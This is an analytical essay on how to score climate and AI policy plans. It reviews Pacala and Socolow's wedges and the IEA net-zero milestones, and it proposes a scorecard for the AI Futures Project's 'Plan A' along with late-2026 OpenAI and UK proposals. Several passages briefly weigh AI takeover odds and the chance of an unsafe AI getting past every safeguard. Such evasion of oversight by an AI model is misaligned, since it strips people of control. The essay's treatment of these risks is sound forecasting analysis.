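But the world had carried out part of the plan. One of the wedges was 2,000 gigawatts of solar panels, about 700 times as much as existed in 2004. The world passed that level in 2024, thirty years ahead of schedule, and had more than half of the wind turbines for another wedge. If coal plants had generated all that solar and wind power instead, emissions would have been about a billion tonnes higher. The baseline already assumed some progress of this kind, so a grader can't add the whole billion tonnes to actual emissions before comparing the two. Still, underlying emissions probably grew faster than Pacala and Socolow expected, and partial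 adoption made their baseline look more accurate than it was.

The solar panels are also a rare example of a conditional forecast whose condition came true. 2,000 gigawatts of solar panels and 700 gigawatts of new nuclear plants were each one of the plan's 15 wedges, so the two should replace about the same amount of coal power. The nuclear plants would generate roughly 5,500 terawatt-hours a year. People installed the panels decades early, but in 2024 the world's solar panels generated about 2,100 terawatt-hours, or about two-fifths of the expected electricity. The main reason is that an average panel produces a much smaller share of its maximum output over a year than the plan implied.

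Socolow reviewed the plan's adoption himself in 2011, in "Wedges Reaffirmed". Emissions had kept rising for seven years, and he calculated that holding them level for the next fifty would now take nine wedges instead of seven. He still thought the approach was right, but he accepted some of the blame for governments ignoring it. He wrote that people like him should have conceded that the news about climate change was unwelcome, that the science was incomplete and that every solution carried risks. This kind of review is unusually useful because it identifies something the author can do differently next time, instead of saying only that nobody listened.

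### Four hundred milestones

The International Energy Agency advises governments, mostly of rich countries, on energy. In May 2021 it published a roadmap for cutting the energy sector's net emissions to zero by 2050, with more than 400 milestones that are precise enough for anyone to check.

| Milestone in the 2021 roadmap | Position in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 630 gigawatts of new solar power a year by 2030 | about 550 to 600 gigawatts |
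| 390 gigawatts of new wind power a year by 2030 | about 120 gigawatts |
| 60% of new cars are electric by 2030 | just over 20% |
| Energy use per unit of output falls by 4% a year to 2030 | about 1% |
| No approvals of new coal plants without carbon capture after 2021 | China alone started building more than 90 gigawatts |
| Energy emissions fall from 34 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 21 billion in 2030 | a record of about 38 billion |

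Counting the milestones the world has reached would be misleading. The solar milestone is nearly complete because Chinese factories made solar panels extremely cheap, not because governments adopted the roadmap. China installed more than half of the new panels itself while continuing to build coal plants. Solar power would probably have grown about as fast if the agency had never published anything. A grader can learn something from this milestone about the agency's technical forecasts, which had been too low on solar for years, but very little about the plan's influence.

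The roadmap also reported that almost half of its emissions cuts in 2050 were to come from technologies that were still prototypes or demonstrations in 2021. In an update two years later, the agency put the share at about 35%. The share fell partly because companies had brought new products such as sodium-ion batteries to market, and partly because the modellers had changed the route to use less hydrogen and carbon capture. A fall in a plan's share of unproven technology is evidence that the original plan was sound only to the extent that engineers made the technology work, rather than planners relying on it less.

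The agency has also changed the goal. Its 2021 pathway kept warming to about 1.5°C, but in the *World Energy Outlook* it published in November 2025, the agency accepted that the world would pass 1.5°C. In the new net-zero pathway, warming peaks at about 1.65°C around the middle of the century and falls back below 1.5°C by 2100 only if people remove a lot of carbon dioxide from the air. An energy minister needs the latest version, because nobody can now follow a route that starts in 2021. Someone grading the plan needs the old version, because a plan that restarts from the present with each edition can never be behind schedule.

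### A scorecard for Plan A

The AI Futures Project keeps revising Plan A, so a scorecard should name one version, perhaps the text after the changes of 23 September 2026. It should also separate the steps with fixed dates from those that depend on the deal. The scenario puts the deal in 2029 by choice, so if the two countries signed in 2031, it would be silly to mark every later step two years late. The table therefore dates those steps from the offer or the signature.

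| Due | Signpost | Score | What would count against the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Congress passes a law on AI transparency | Baseline | No law, though this is a minor detail |
| November 2028 | AI is the main issue in the presidential election | Baseline | AI is well down the list |
| End of 2029 | America offers China a verified slowdown | Adoption | Very little, as they think it unlikely |
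| January 2030 | AI has automated coding | Baseline, if nobody has slowed AI down | It is still years away |
| Two years after a serious offer | China signs | Conditional forecast | China refuses even though it is behind |
| One year after signing | Inspectors have found all but about 1% of AI compute | Conditional forecast | Later discoveries show that they missed much more |
| Ten years after signing | No secret project has built superintelligence | Conditional forecast | One has |
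| End of 2040 | Any deal is still in good condition | Conditional forecast | Very little, as they give it even odds |

Most of these still need exact wording and a judge. For the election, the judge could use Gallup's regular question about the most important problem facing the country, and require that more people name AI than any other problem. The election matters because the president in the story relies on it for the authority to act. In the August grading of AI 2027, the group's biggest error was its forecast that the public would care more about AI. The survey it had chosen showed no increase. The graders say AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier and wonder whether they picked the wrong survey. They may be right, but they would be more convincing if they chose a better one before 2028.

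Automated coding already has a fairly exact definition, which is the point when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Halstead gives a 60% chance that this happens by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, if nothing but technology holds it back. The usual way to score such a forecast is to square the gap between the probability and the result, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Halstead's penalty for the 2030 forecast would be 0.16 (0.4 squared) if AI automates coding by then and 0.36 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast would get 0.25 in both cases. One event can't show much at these odds, so the scorecard would need a dozen or more forecasts like this.

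Plan A puts its chance of adoption at 3–15%, so that forecast will score well if governments ignore the plan. If a scorecard combined everything into one number, the plan's score would rise because it had failed to persuade governments.

Adoption should also be scored on smaller measures, because governments are more likely to adopt parts of the plan than all of it. Rodriguez and Cox list several that Kokotajlo wants soon, including chip tracking, whistleblower protection, and a rule that companies use perhaps 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research. Each of these would be easy to check. The scorecard should leave out another item on the list, "enforcing or repealing export controls", because almost any policy change would satisfy it.

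The fourth score, for whether following the plan helped, is the hardest to assign. *Executive summary*, an unofficial guide to Plan A by the blogger hardlyworking1, covers seven ways the plan could run into trouble. For several of them, such as an unsafe AI getting past every safeguard, its answer is that the status quo would still be worse. That belief is reasonable, but no signpost can test it, because we can't observe what happens both with the plan and without it.

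The result could still show whether Greenblatt or Larsen and Kokotajlo had the better picture of the danger. Greenblatt gave an 80% chance of avoiding an AI takeover if America follows Plan C, while Larsen and Kokotajlo gave 30%. If America follows Plan C and no takeover happens, a neutral reader should therefore shift the odds towards Greenblatt's view by a factor of about 2.7. If a takeover happens, the odds should shift the other way by a factor of 3.5. Neither result would show directly how Plan A would have gone.

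### What had moved by December 2026

Nothing in the table was due yet, but two proposals in late November resembled parts of the plan. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 23 November Jakub Pachocki suggested that all AI companies accept shared limits. He proposed measuring them by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for agreed limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up.

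The same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that countries must urgently agree that humans will always keep control of AI. The official account is *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes America and China, to reach a deal in 2027.

Neither proposal counts as adoption. OpenAI's limits resemble the capability ceiling that America and China raise together in Plan A, but OpenAI was addressing other companies, and a promise between companies involves no foreign inspectors or count of the world's chips. Burnham's call is closer because it asks governments for an agreement, but so far it commits them only to a principle. It also suggests another signpost. If the G20 makes a deal by the end of 2027, a grader can check whether it gives any country the right to inspect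 another's data centres.

OpenAI's proposal bears more directly on one of Plan A's predictions. In a passage that hardlyworking1 quotes, Plan A predicts that the leading AI companies will strongly oppose it and find reasons to keep accumulating power. OpenAI's request for limits on its own products is slightly at odds with this, but it is weak evidence against the prediction because OpenAI hasn't offered to publish its research, which is the part of Plan A that would hurt the company most.

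If companies agreed on limits and kept to them, they would also spoil the test of the baseline. Suppose AI hasn't automated coding by January 2030. The authors could say the limits had slowed it down, critics could say it was never going to happen by then, and both explanations would fit. A grader would need an estimate, made before the limits took effect, of how much they were likely to slow progress.

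Plan A came out in July, and by the end of November a leading company and a prime minister were both asking for something similar. The timing doesn't show that the scenario influenced them, because both had other reasons. OpenAI has had its own framework since 2023 for requiring safeguards as models become more capable, and its new proposal could easily have grown out of that.

Burnham's reasons are better documented. The day before he spoke, the government's AI Security Institute sent him a letter, which he read from in the committee. The institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to the Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham also said there was evidence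 that AI had assisted a cyberattack on a British ministry the week before. Liam Byrne, an MP who questioned him, notes in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that a report he helped produce had set out many of the same principles two weeks earlier. Byrne has an interest in saying so, but his report is at least as plausible a source for Burnham's principles as a scenario by an American nonprofit.

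People who face the same problem often arrive at similar answers, and a limit that rises in steps is a fairly obvious answer to AI that improves too fast, so a policy with such a limit may not have come from the scenario. To show influence, a historian would want early drafts that cite the scenario, or officials who say it changed their minds and can explain what they thought before. Copied oddities would also be strong evidence, such as a draft treaty that puts America's data centres in Mongolia, as the scenario does. Mapmakers used to invent a street or two for the same reason, so that they could recognise a stolen map.
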